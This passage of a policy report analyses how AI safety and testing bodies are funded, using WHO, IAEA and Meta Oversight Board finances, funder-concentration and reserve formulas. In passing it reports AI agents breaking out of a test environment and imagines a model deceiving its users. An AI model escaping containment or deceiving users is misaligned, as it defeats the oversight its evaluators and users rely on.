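Having many donors protects a body less if they all own similar assets. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. The funders tied to these investors, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for 77% of the AI safety giving that Manifund expects in 2026.

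If AI companies' valuations fell sharply and these five funders halved their giving, the field would lose about $717 million, more than it received from everyone in 2025. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook and Schmidt's from Google, and a foundation can keep its grants steady for a few years by spending savings. But Meta and Google have also invested heavily in AI, so their shares would probably fall in the same crash.

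A crash would make testers cheaper to recruit, since AI companies would probably cut pay and hiring. Existing models would still be in use and would still need testing. A levy with a total fixed in law would be more reliable than donations, provided the developers paying it stayed in business.

Many people in the field expect funding to grow sharply. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicts billions of dollars, partly from AI companies' staff. So far this is mostly hope. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. An evaluator that doubles its staff now because Anthropic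 might list its shares next year risks the money not arriving, as did the people who left their jobs for Future Fund grants in 2022.

### How donors shape the work

A donor can change a field's research without interfering with its findings, by choosing what to fund. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of applications. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists work that it wants somebody to start, including better specifications for how models should behave and policy advice in neglected countries. Most researchers would ignore the same list from a small foundation, but Coefficient provides more than half the money, so ambitious people have good reason to read its list before choosing a project.

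A donor's spending can reveal strong preferences. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, cited by Longterm Wiki, found that evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024. The count is incomplete, and it can't show whether researchers changed their plans to get the money or already wanted to build evaluations. Either way, people with other ideas had less money to compete for.

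Coefficient's own account is the best evidence that concentrated funding causes mistakes. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of this work in the meantime. The account is credible because an organisation rarely gains by admitting such an error.

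New donors will correct errors like this only if they judge projects for themselves. Coefficient's partnerships team already advised more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in October 2025, and it complained in its recruitment post that a tiny number of advisers vet most of the opportunities. Having ten donors who follow the same adviser protects a body if one of them goes bankrupt, but not if the adviser decides that the body's work no longer matters.

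Donors do give short grants, as critics complain, but they also give longer ones. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, offers new projects money for six to twelve months. Coefficient's recent large grants last longer. It funded Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, for two years and Epoch for three. Short grants are hardest on small bodies. If a donor takes three months to decide, the director of a one-year project has to apply for more money by the ninth month, often before the project has results to show.

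Donors can also withdraw support because of what a grantee says. On 3 October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, three days after announcing it. It cited public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF objected to his statements, not to a research result, and a donor may reasonably refuse to support views it finds offensive. But other grantees can't easily tell which statements a donor will tolerate, so they may avoid even acceptable ones.

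Claims that evaluators soften their criticism to please donors rest mainly on testimony, and the most cautious people are the least likely to speak. There seems to be no study of AI donors like the comparison of bond ratings before and after issuers began to pay. A researcher could, for example, compare how Anthropic's models are judged by evaluators funded by its 2021 investors and by evaluators funded by donors with no stake in the company.

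## Paying for a body that serves many countries

A donor can stop giving at any time. Governments that set up a body together can make a firmer commitment by agreeing to pay assessed contributions (membership dues). The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both charge such dues, but both ran short of money in 2025 and 2026.

### How states divide a bill

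Many international bodies copy or adapt the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which sets every UN member's percentage for 2025 to 2027. The calculation has four main steps:

1. Take each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years so that one unusual year doesn't move its share much.
2. Subtract an allowance for foreign debt.
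3. Reduce the figure for countries whose income per head is below the world average. The reduction is 80% of the gap, so a country at half the average has 40% taken off.
4. Apply the limits. Every member pays at least 0.001%, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%, and nobody pays more than 22%.

Other members cover the amounts these reductions and limits remove. The United States pays 22% and China 20.004%, while Japan, in third place, pays 6.93%. India pays 1.106%, less than half of South Korea's share, although India's economy is much larger.

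The ceiling is a political choice. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), for example, says it follows the UN scale but sets its own ceiling at 25%. To see what a ceiling does, suppose ten countries share the cost of a $30 million AI testing body, and one of them, Member A, has as much national income as the other nine together. The incomes are invented, and the calculation leaves out the adjustments for debt and low income.

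| Member | National income ($tn) | No ceiling ($m) | 22% ceiling ($m) | After A leaves ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 15.00 | 6.60 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3.00 | 4.68 | 6.00 |
| C | 5 | 2.50 | 3.90 | 5.00 |
| D and E, each | 4 | 2.00 | 3.12 | 4.00 |
| F and G, each | 3 | 1.50 | 2.34 | 3.00 |
| H and I, each | 2 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| J | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **60** | **30.00** | **30.00** | **30.00** |

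Without a ceiling, each member pays $0.5 million per trillion dollars of income. With a ceiling, A pays $6.6 million and the other nine divide the remaining $23.4 million, so their bills rise by 56%. In return, they are less exposed to A's departure, because they already pay part of what it would add to their bills. If A leaves, the body loses 22% of its income instead of half, and the other members' bills rise by 28% instead of doubling.

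The last column assumes that the nine agree to make up the whole loss. Treaty bodies do rescale dues when their membership is smaller than the UN's. The secretariat of the UN's biodiversity convention, for example, raises Brazil's share from 1.411% to 2.164% for a biosafety agreement that the United States never joined (CBD, 2025). But the agreement's members knew from the start who would be paying. When a large member leaves suddenly, the others have already set their budgets, so the body will probably have to make cuts first.

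A small body also needs a higher minimum contribution than the UN's, which is 0.001% of the budget. For a body with a $30 million budget, that would be $300 a year, probably less than the cost of collecting it.

### When a state doesn't pay

States owe their dues under international law, but nobody can seize the money if they don't pay. Instead, they usually lose their vote. Nine countries, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, had already lost their votes when WHO's annual assembly opened in May 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Iran paid enough of its arrears to keep its vote. The penalty therefore works on some states that value their vote and can afford their dues, but it has little effect on a country that is at war or wants to leave anyway.

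Assessed contributions reduce *d* in the leverage formula (the share a funder may lawfully withhold) to zero, but a powerful state willing to break the rule can withhold nearly all of its contribution, so its effective *d* is close to one.

Late payment can also leave an organisation with less cash in a later year. UN rules require the Secretariat to return unspent money to members as credits against future dues. The UN says this applies even when it underspent because members paid late or never paid. Missing dues force it to cut spending, the cuts produce credits, and members then pay less in a later year.

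### How WHO came to rely on earmarked money

Dues provided about three quarters of WHO's revenue in the 1970s, according to *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023). In the early 1980s the World Health Assembly, where all members vote, stopped raising dues except to match inflation. In 1993 it ended the inflation adjustment too. Voluntary contributions overtook dues around that time.

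By 2020–21, dues were only 12% of the money that reached WHO's programme budget, according to Iwunna and colleagues. WHO (2025) puts the share at 16% because it divides by the $5.8 billion that members had approved, not the $8.0 billion that arrived during the pandemic.

WHO receives three kinds of voluntary contributions. It can spend core contributions on anything in its budget and thematic contributions within a broad field, but it can spend specified contributions only on the donor's chosen project. In 2021 it signed 1,300 agreements for voluntary contributions. By 2025, specified contributions made up 91% of the voluntary total, according to *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

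The member states voted for the freezes themselves. A government gets one vote in the assembly however much it pays in dues, but it can attach its own conditions to a voluntary grant. Rich members therefore had a reason to keep dues low and give the rest voluntarily.

In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31. An independent panel on pandemic preparedness had recommended two thirds. Members approved a 20% rise for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27, and they are due to decide on the next in May 2027.

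So far the results are poor. Dues should have covered 23% of WHO's 2024–25 base budget, which pays for its regular work. They covered 17%, according to Think Global Health, largely because the United States stopped paying. If every member pays, the second rise will bring dues to about $1.38 billion, a third of the new $4.2 billion base budget. If the United States still doesn't pay its 22% of dues, the share will be about a quarter. Part of even that increase from 17% would come from cuts to the budget.

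WHO also depends on a few large contributors. Ten of them provided 60% of the money for its base budget in 2024–25, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025).

### What the American withdrawal cost

The United States was usually the largest of those payers. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), its dues were fairly steady, at $109 million to $122 million a year between 2017 and 2024. Its voluntary payments ranged from $105 million to $694 million over the past decade. Dues and voluntary payments together made up 15.6% of WHO's revenue in 2022–23.

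President Trump announced the US withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, and the government declared it complete a year later. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the decision to WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states' political influence. WHO disputes that the withdrawal is complete. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in April 2026 that the United States must first pay its arrears, according to Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief* (2026). Health Policy Watch reports that the assembly has agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid, but this is a weak threat against a government that says it has already left.

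The year's notice gave WHO little protection, because the money stopped almost at once. Dues proved no more reliable than grants once the payer decided to leave. By the end of March 2025, WHO had written off $261 million in expected dues and lost $259 million in unspent voluntary money.

The planned base budget for 2026–27 fell 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The drop in spending power is smaller, because the $5.3 billion would have been an increase. The new budget is about 15% lower than the base budget for 2024–25.

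*WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that WHO had recorded 2,507 staff departures by 13 March 2026, including 1,232 that came directly from abolished posts. The workforce had shrunk by 9.4% by December 2025, and WHO expected the cut to reach nearly a quarter by the middle of 2026. KFF reports that WHO had eliminated almost 3,000 positions by June 2025, but most people seem to have left later, based on WHO's own counts.

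WHO's director-general told a budget committee in January that, without the higher dues, about 3,000 staff would have had to leave (WHO, 2026). He was defending an unpopular increase, but the claim is plausible because WHO could spend the other members' extra dues on any salary.

### Which work lost out

In March 2025, WHO had secured or expected 96% of the money in its base budget, yet it was $317 million short for salaries. It could not move most of the money to where the staff were. Programmes for universal health coverage, which include most of the work on particular diseases, had 108% of their approved budget, while protection against health emergencies had 62%. WHO attributes the strong funding of the disease programmes to earmarked contributions, and says this money "cannot be redistributed towards underfunded areas".

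This imbalance predates the American withdrawal. Emergency work had only 52% of its budget in September 2024, before Trump's election. The withdrawal then removed some of the flexible money that WHO had been using to fill such gaps.

The consequences became visible in May 2026, when a severe Ebola outbreak struck the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the first response to an outbreak, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. Its emergency operations, which rely on separate appeals to donors, were $553 million short, according to Sassmannshausen.

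WHO also gave up some work. It stopped leading certain clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health, and handed over logistics for transferring medical technology. Some disease surveillance moved to Germany. Headquarters shrank from 67 departments to 36, Think Global Health reports.

Earmarking probably decided which programmes had money to spare, but it can't explain every closure. WHO says the tuberculosis trials were no longer strategically relevant and others could do the logistics better. But managers naturally prefer to describe cuts as strategic, and WHO's published figures don't trace each closure to the loss of a particular grant. CGD reports that the cuts were deepest at headquarters, where it thinks WHO should concentrate its staff, but it doesn't know whether WHO or its members wanted this.

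An AI body with the same pattern could have a well-funded programme on biological risks, because a donor cares about them, but nobody to test a model that has started to deceive its users. The specified grants would still look generous in the annual accounts. Before the body accepts any specified money, its founders could require that dues cover the cost of all permanent staff.

### Nuclear inspections paid for from dues

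The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its statute requires all members to share the cost of these inspections, called safeguards. Other work relies more on voluntary money, especially help for poorer countries that want to use nuclear technology in medicine or farming. Voluntary contributions also supplement the inspections budget and paid for part of the extra monitoring in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal.

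Paying for inspections mainly from dues protects the inspectors' freedom to choose sites. A government can't pay its dues on condition that inspectors visit only its rivals, or withhold only the part that pays for inspecting its own reactors. If it withholds dues to weaken inspections, it weakens them everywhere. WHO's emergency programme never had this protection, because donors could fund a disease programme and leave emergency work underfunded.

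Dues do not guarantee that cash will arrive on time. The IAEA says its members must pay by the first day of the year or within 30 days of its request, whichever is later. Many pay much later, and at the end of 2025 members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's bill, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The agency had spent 99.8% of its regular budget by then, so it had almost no slack.

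In mid-2026, the IAEA's director general warned that the agency could pay for its operations only until the middle of August. EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* records that more than half of the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest. The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget and increasingly pay late, according to the Korea Times column *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (2026). Some of the delay is routine, because since the 1980s the United States has paid much of its dues to international bodies from the budget year that starts in October. If that year's appropriation is late, IAEA salaries can be late too.

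The director general, Rafael Grossi, has given such warnings before. In 2023, when members owed more than €200 million, he said the agency would "run out of money" within a month, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The agency kept working, and repeated warnings can make members complacent. But interruptions harm inspections more than they harm most work, because inspectors who miss several months at a site may be unable to establish later what happened to the material.

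The IAEA and WHO are not fully comparable, because treaties oblige many states to accept nuclear inspections and WHO has a much wider range of work. Still, WHO had plenty of money for some programmes and too little for others, while the whole IAEA faced the same date when its cash would run out. An AI testing body with some savings could survive a late payment more easily than it could survive donors choosing its tests.

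### How the international AI bodies are paid

Existing international AI bodies mostly review evidence and coordinate national work, and none has inspectors. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its first thematic brief, on 21 September 2026, examined how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe.

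The International AI Safety Report is a separate review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The network of national institutes began in 2024 with ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The table's last column lists points a funder should confirm, some of which may already be public.

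| Body | Payer | Term | To confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The UN, apparently from existing resources, with room for voluntary gifts | Three years for members; the UN's regular budget is annual | Yearly cost and the voluntary share |
| International AI Safety Report | The British government, whose AI Security Institute provides the secretariat | The institute's spending plan runs to 2029/30 | Yearly cost, and whether the plan covers the secretariat |
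| Institutes' network | Each government pays for its own institute's part | Depends on each national budget | Any joint fund, and who pays for coordination |

If the panel does rely on existing resources, it has no dues of its own and competes with the rest of the UN Secretariat for money during a cash crisis. In 2026 the United States owed the UN $2.04 billion and China $429 million, according to the UN. Late payment by these two governments could slow the panel's work even though it has the broadest possible membership behind it.

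The safety report is more vulnerable to a single government's decision. More than 30 countries nominate advisers to it, but its secretariat belongs to one British institute, whose parent department the British government has decided to disband. Each country's share of the cost would be small. If the secretariat cost $3 million a year and the ten countries in the example divided it with a 22% ceiling, country A would pay $660,000 and country J $78,000. Persuading ten finance ministries to commit even these sums would take longer than finding the money in one department's budget, which is probably why Britain paid for it alone.

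The network avoids that negotiation because every institute covers its own costs. If one government withdraws, the others can keep testing but must divide its work. Joint projects are more fragile. At the network's first meeting in November 2024, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and related work. One funder was USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

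### Many members or few

Universal membership spreads the cost less than one might expect, although cost-sharing is the usual financial argument for it. On the UN's current scale of assessments, the ten largest payers cover 72% of the bill and the other 183 members cover 28%. If those ten founded a $30 million AI body alone, they would forgo only about $8.3 million in dues from the other members.

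The better argument for a universal body is that more countries would accept its results. Countries without a leading developer will still use the models and suffer from accidents, and they have little reason to trust tests by a group that excludes them. A universal body can also include both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. A group of American allies would struggle to get access to unreleased Chinese systems, and China could dismiss its reports as a rival's propaganda.

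But each additional government can also delay a budget or narrow a mandate. WHO's members can outvote an objector, but they usually seek consensus, which gives a determined minority something close to a veto. In 2026 they considered a WHO-led review of how global health organisations divide their work. The proposal reached the assembly with a sentence, absent from earlier drafts, that barred the review from suggesting changes to any organisation's mandate. CGD suspects last-minute lobbying, though it offers no direct evidence. It wants a smaller group, perhaps starting with the African Union, Britain and the EU, to prepare an alternative.

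A small group can decide faster, and its members can more easily agree on secret work such as tests for cyberattacks. Each member also has more power. If A left the ten-member body, the body would lose 22% of its income even with a ceiling, and a group of four equal payers would lose 25% if any member left. The other members might soften an argument with A to keep it from leaving, even if A made no threat.

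All members of the IAEA share the cost of inspections, but a 35-member board handles most disputes over them and can decide by vote. An AI body could divide funding and decisions in the same way. A few governments could found it now, with a contribution scale that sets what each later member would owe and a board that stays the same size as others join. Each new member would then reduce what the founders pay without gaining the power to stop a test on its own.

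## Combining funders, holding reserves and testing for the loss of one

A body with ten paying members can still close if its largest payer leaves. Anyone who has a body's accounts and funding agreements can check its exposure, whether the payers are governments, companies or donors:

1. List every payer and its share of annual income, pricing in-kind support at replacement cost.
2. Group the payers who would probably leave together, and count each group as one.
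3. Calculate the effective number of funders and note the largest share.
4. Remove each group in turn and work out how many months the reserves would last.
5. Compare that period with the time it would take to replace the money.

### Counting the funders

The effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of the squared income shares:

*N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)*

If three funders provide 70%, 20% and 10% of the income, the squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. They add up to 0.54, so *N* is 1.85, and the body's income is slightly more concentrated than if it had two equal funders. With five equal funders, *N* is 5.

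Economists measure market concentration with this sum of squares, which they call the Herfindahl index. Researchers who study non-profits usually apply it to types of income, such as donations and fees, instead of individual payers. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) shows how much the result depends on how income sources are grouped. In its example, one organisation gets $1, $49 and $50 from three sources, and another gets $25, $25 and $50. Merging the first two sources gives both organisations an index of 0.50, or two effective sources. Keeping them separate gives the first organisation 2.0 effective sources and the second 2.7.

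Sources that would fail together should be counted as one, although merging independent sources hides information. Suppose three of a body's five equal funders hold most of their wealth in the same AI company's shares. A crash in those shares would hit all three, so they count as one source providing 60% of the money, alongside two providing 20% each, and *N* falls from 5 to 2.3. Manifund's forecast of AI safety philanthropy in 2026 implies about 3.0 effective funders for the whole field, but only 1.6 if the five with ties to leading developers count as one.

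How funders should be grouped depends on the threat. The American agencies that once sponsored the CVE catalogue would count as separate funders if the threat were a contracting error, but as one funder if it were a presidential order. A board should repeat the calculation for each event it fears, such as a change of government, a market crash or an unwelcome report.

It should also publish the largest funder's share of income alongside *N*. A body with one funder at 50% and ten at 5% each would lose half its income if the large funder left, even though its effective number of 3.6 sounds fairly safe.

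### How long the reserves would last

Runway is the number of months a body can keep working on its reserves after losing a given income:

*runway = 12 × reserves ÷ (annual spending − remaining income)*

The table applies this to a body that receives and spends £10 million a year and holds £4 million in reserve.

| Funders | Effective number | Largest loss from one event | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
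| 70%, 20% and 10% | 1.85 | £7m a year | 7 months |
| Five equal funders | 5 | £2m a year | 24 months |
| Five equal funders, of which three would leave together | 2.3 | £6m a year | 8 months |

The calculation should include only money the body is free to spend. Its bank balance may include grants for particular projects, which it can't use to pay other staff. The balance may also include money the body might have to return, as grantees of the FTX Future Fund discovered when their donor went bankrupt. If £1 million of the £4 million is restricted, the body could keep operating for about five months after losing the 70% funder, instead of seven.

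If a large funder takes a year to replace, the body with the 70% funder needs £7 million in reserve, while the body with five independent equal funders needs £2 million. If each saved £500,000 a year, the first would need 14 years to build its reserve and the second would need four. Diversification and reserves are therefore partial substitutes, so a body that can't find more funders needs larger reserves.

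Reserves also make a body more independent, because they raise the leverage formula's *r*, the fraction of a funder's money that the body could replace in time. If replacement money would arrive after 12 months, *r* is 0 with seven months of runway and 1 with 12 months. With the longer runway, the funder's threat to leave no longer puts the work at risk, even though its share of income is the same.

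Funders sometimes object that money held in reserve isn't being spent on testing. This is a fair objection if the reserve keeps growing, so the board should set a maximum as well as a minimum. A government institute usually can't hold a reserve, because its unspent money goes back to the treasury. It would need a law that lets it carry money forward, or a funder that must give long notice before withdrawing. The test for the loss of one funder should also cover developers that supply access to unreleased models, by counting the evaluations that would stop if a developer withdrew that access.

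### The price of needing nobody

An endowment is a fund that a body invests and keeps, spending only part of it each year. The sum it needs is

*endowment = annual spending ÷ annual draw*

A body that spends £10 million a year and draws 4% of its endowment annually needs an endowment of £250 million. If it draws 3%, it needs £333 million. Endowing the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million budget at a 4% draw would take £1.65 billion.

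A 4% draw keeps its purchasing power only if investments earn about 4% a year more than inflation. Keeping pace with inflation may not be enough for a body that tests AI, because its computing costs could rise much faster than prices in general. If a £250 million endowment lost 30% of its value, a 4% draw would fall from £10 million to £7 million, which is like losing a funder with a 30% share. An endowment invested heavily in AI companies could suffer such a loss at the same time as the body's donors lose money.

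A fund that the body gradually spends is cheaper. If investments earn 4% above inflation, £100 million provides £10 million a year for about 13 years. The body then has to persuade someone to refill the fund, so funders can still stop paying if its work is bad.

### What the research says about having many sources

Non-profit managers often hear that they should diversify their income. In *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019), Hung and Hager pooled dozens of studies and found a small positive association, on average, between diversification and financial health. In their summary for managers in Nonprofit Quarterly, they write that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm, and that the arguments for and against it are about even.

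Studies disagree partly because they measure financial health and income concentration differently. Some define financial health as steady income, others as growth, profit margins or survival, and a change that improves one of these can worsen another. Chikoto and colleagues tested four versions of the concentration index on 103,701 American non-profits, grouping income into between three and 13 types. The broader groupings often made the relationship between concentration and financial health look weaker than it was.

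Portfolio theory, which explains how investors reduce risk by holding different assets, predicts that diversification makes income steadier but lower on average. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* concludes that non-profits shouldn't assume this trade-off holds. The type of income matters too. An analysis in Nonprofit Quarterly found that an organisation's main source of income predicted its profitability better than the number of sources did.

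Diversification may also fail when a body most needs it. Choi's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, followed American non-profits from 2004 to 2012. Those with more types of income had steadier revenue in normal times, but the advantage faded during the recession that began in 2008, when several sources fell together. Government grants and fees for services made revenue steadier, while investment income made it more volatile. Choi advises all non-profits to hold reserves.

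Her results also differ by field. Education, health and human service organisations gained no significant stability from diversification. Diversified arts and public-benefit groups had somewhat more stable revenue before the recession, lost that advantage during it and had less stable revenue afterwards. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that diversification harmed the finances of 11,335 emergency organisations between 2003 and 2020. Emergency groups are perhaps the closest comparison for a body that investigates AI incidents, since neither can control when it will be needed.

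This research is only a rough guide to single-funder dependence, because most of it counts types of income rather than funders. By that count, a body with a grant and a contract from the same ministry is more diversified than a body with grants from five unrelated foundations. Measures of financial health also don't show whether diversified bodies publish more honest findings.

The case for several funders therefore rests more on arithmetic than on the average result for charities. Suppose each funder has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The expected loss for the £10 million body is £1 million a year whether it has one funder, five or ten. But the chance of losing everything falls from one in ten with one funder to one in 100,000 with five. The chance of losing at least one funder rises to 41% with five and 65% with ten. With more funders, losses are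 smaller but more frequent, which suits a body with moderate reserves.

Each additional funder brings less benefit than the last. Replacing a single funder with five equal ones cuts the largest single loss from £10 million to £2 million, but increasing the number from five to ten cuts it only to £1 million. At the staffing rates assumed for the invented American institute, those five extra funders would cost about £400,000 a year in administration, or 4% of this smaller budget. Around five independent funders is therefore a sensible target for a body of this size.

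Hung and Hager describe costs that don't appear in that estimate. A government grant may not cover the full cost of the work it requires, so the body has to top it up with unrestricted money. A new source of income can also reduce income from an old one. In their example, a museum visitor buys a book that earns the museum $15, decides he has done his part and ignores an appeal to which he would have given $150. A donor to an AI tester might similarly stop giving when the government starts funding it.

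Funders can also make conflicting demands. One may want every result published within a month, while another wants cyber findings kept secret. A body can avoid much of this by offering every funder the same agreement, with one annual report and one set of audited accounts. It will lose some money from funders who insist on special terms, but it won't have to negotiate publication rules separately with each funder.

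### What happened to the Oversight Board's trust

In 2019 Meta committed $130 million to a trust to fund its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions about what people may post. In 2022 Meta promised another $150 million. The Board said at the time that these contributions are irrevocable and that the trust may spend them only on the Board's operation. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) describes the second sum as a three-year commitment, an average of $50 million a year.

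Later commitments were smaller. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Meta had told the Board's members that it might stop paying after 2028, and staff expected more layoffs.

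In May 2026 Meta added $13 million. The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would go into the same irrevocable trust and secure the Board's operations through 2028. The top-up is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024, although the trust presumably still held some of the earlier money.

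There is no report that Meta tried to take back any of the money it had paid. But the trust was spending its capital, so Meta regained its leverage as the balance fell. The share Meta may withhold, *d* in the leverage formula, was close to zero while the trust was full and rises towards one as the balance runs down.

A permanent endowment would have cost much more. At a 4% draw, the first $280 million would have produced $11.2 million a year, less than a quarter of the $50 million that Meta was then providing. Endowing $30 million a year would have taken $750 million, or about 2% of Meta's 2023 profit. Meta could have afforded that, but in 2019 nobody knew whether the Board would work well, so Meta could reasonably have refused to fund it permanently.

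In April 2025, before the cuts, the Board rebuked Meta for "hastily" ending its American fact-checking programme, but the evidence that the cuts were punishment is weak. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) points out that Meta had spent the year dismantling much of its own moderation system, so it may simply have lost interest in moderation. According to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, the company has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations.

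The trust also couldn't protect the Board's supply of work or its ability to find other funders. In 2022 Meta withdrew a request for the Board's advice on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, Axios reports. More recently, the Board took formal steps towards working with other companies, but Meta had so far declined to go ahead, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. A developer that sets up a similar trust for an AI auditor should state in the founding documents that the auditor may take work and money from others without the developer's consent.

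The Board had more warning than many bodies get. It learned in spring 2026 that its money might end after 2028, more than two and a half years later, whereas the CVE programme's board had about a day's notice.

### A charity attached to a public agency

A public institute that can't easily accept private money could receive it through a separate charity. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes that Congress authorise one for NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The foundation would have its own board and raise money from donors and companies for work that supports NIST. It could pay for fellowships that compete with private salaries, run prize competitions and quickly fund tests of new AI models.

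The model is the CDC Foundation, which supports America's public health agency. Congress authorised it in 1992, and since 1995 it has raised $2.2 billion for 1,400 programmes. During the COVID-19 pandemic it raised and spent money faster than the agency could have through normal procedures. But a foundation takes time to set up. Congress authorised a similar one for the Department of Energy in August 2022, and its first board took office only in May 2024.

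The main danger is that donors will influence the agency through the charity. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, describes allegations that the National Football League tried to influence which researchers would study brain damage with money it had given through the foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The report also discusses Coca-Cola's donations to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet. An AI developer that paid for a NIST test of its own type of model would have a similar interest in who ran the test.

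The proposal would bar donors from decisions about projects, require them to disclose their interests and ban anonymous gifts. These rules would help, but donors would still be expected to name projects they would like to fund, even though the proposal says donations won't determine which projects the foundation chooses. A company could then pay for tests where its models do well and leave other tests unfunded, without giving any instructions. A stricter rule would put all gifts from AI companies and their owners into one pool and let NIST choose the projects.

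A foundation would also add less security than one might expect from the number of donors. If five donors gave CAISI $1 million each on top of its $10 million appropriation, the effective number of funders would rise from 1 to 2.1. But against the threat of another White House order like those of 2026, the effective number would still be 1. The proposal names Open Philanthropy and Eric and Wendy Schmidt as examples of philanthropic interest in AI. Both already support AI safety, so a crash or a change of strategy could reduce funding for both CAISI and the private evaluators at once.

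For these reasons, a foundation is better suited to funding extra work than core salaries. It could pay for urgent tests or hold an emergency fund. Congress should still pay the permanent staff, and the law could tie the foundation's transfers to a minimum appropriation, as it does with drug companies' fees.

### Committing two years of money before the first finding

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a small organisation that would judge whether AI laboratories can explain who has the power to stop a dangerous project. The proposal would protect this body by having laboratories and large investors pay into a pooled account, capping each contributor's share at 20%, and requiring the payers to commit two years of funding before the body published its first judgement. The body would close if no laboratory or fund took part within two years.

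Committing the money early means that no payer can react to the first judgement by refusing to pay for the second. This protection weakens as the two years pass. If the first judgement came in month three, six-monthly updates would follow in months nine, 15 and 21. The payers would read the last one just as they were deciding whether to renew. The members who make the judgements would serve three-year terms, so they would have a year left when the guaranteed money ran out.

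A rolling commitment would solve both problems. In January 2027 the payers would commit money for 2027 and 2028, and each January after that they would add another year. The body would always have at least a year of guaranteed funding, and a payer that wanted to leave would have to give at least a year's notice. To match the members' terms, the payers could initially commit money for three years instead of two.

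The 20% limit guarantees an effective number of at least five, but it can also stop the body from accepting money it needs. If one of only five payers leaves, the other four would each provide 25% and break the limit. As with caps on a levy, the limit works only if there are enough large payers. The body could start with eight payers, or allow itself a year to replace one that leaves. It should also check groups of payers against the limit, because a fall in AI share prices would hurt the laboratories and their investors at once.

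### A plan for losing the largest funder

A continuity plan sets out what a body will do if a funder leaves, and the board should agree on it while the money is still arriving. For example, the £10 million body whose main funder provides £7 million has an unrestricted reserve of £4 million, but its board sets aside £2 million of that for closing down. This covers three months' staff pay, redundancy payments, the end of the lease and the safe transfer of data. The body can't count on other funders for these costs, because they may stop paying once it announces its closure.

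With the other £2 million, the body could carry on at full size for three and a half months after the main funder's money stopped. If it had already reduced its spending to £6 million, the same sum would last eight months. Deciding early which work to keep would therefore give it more than four extra months.

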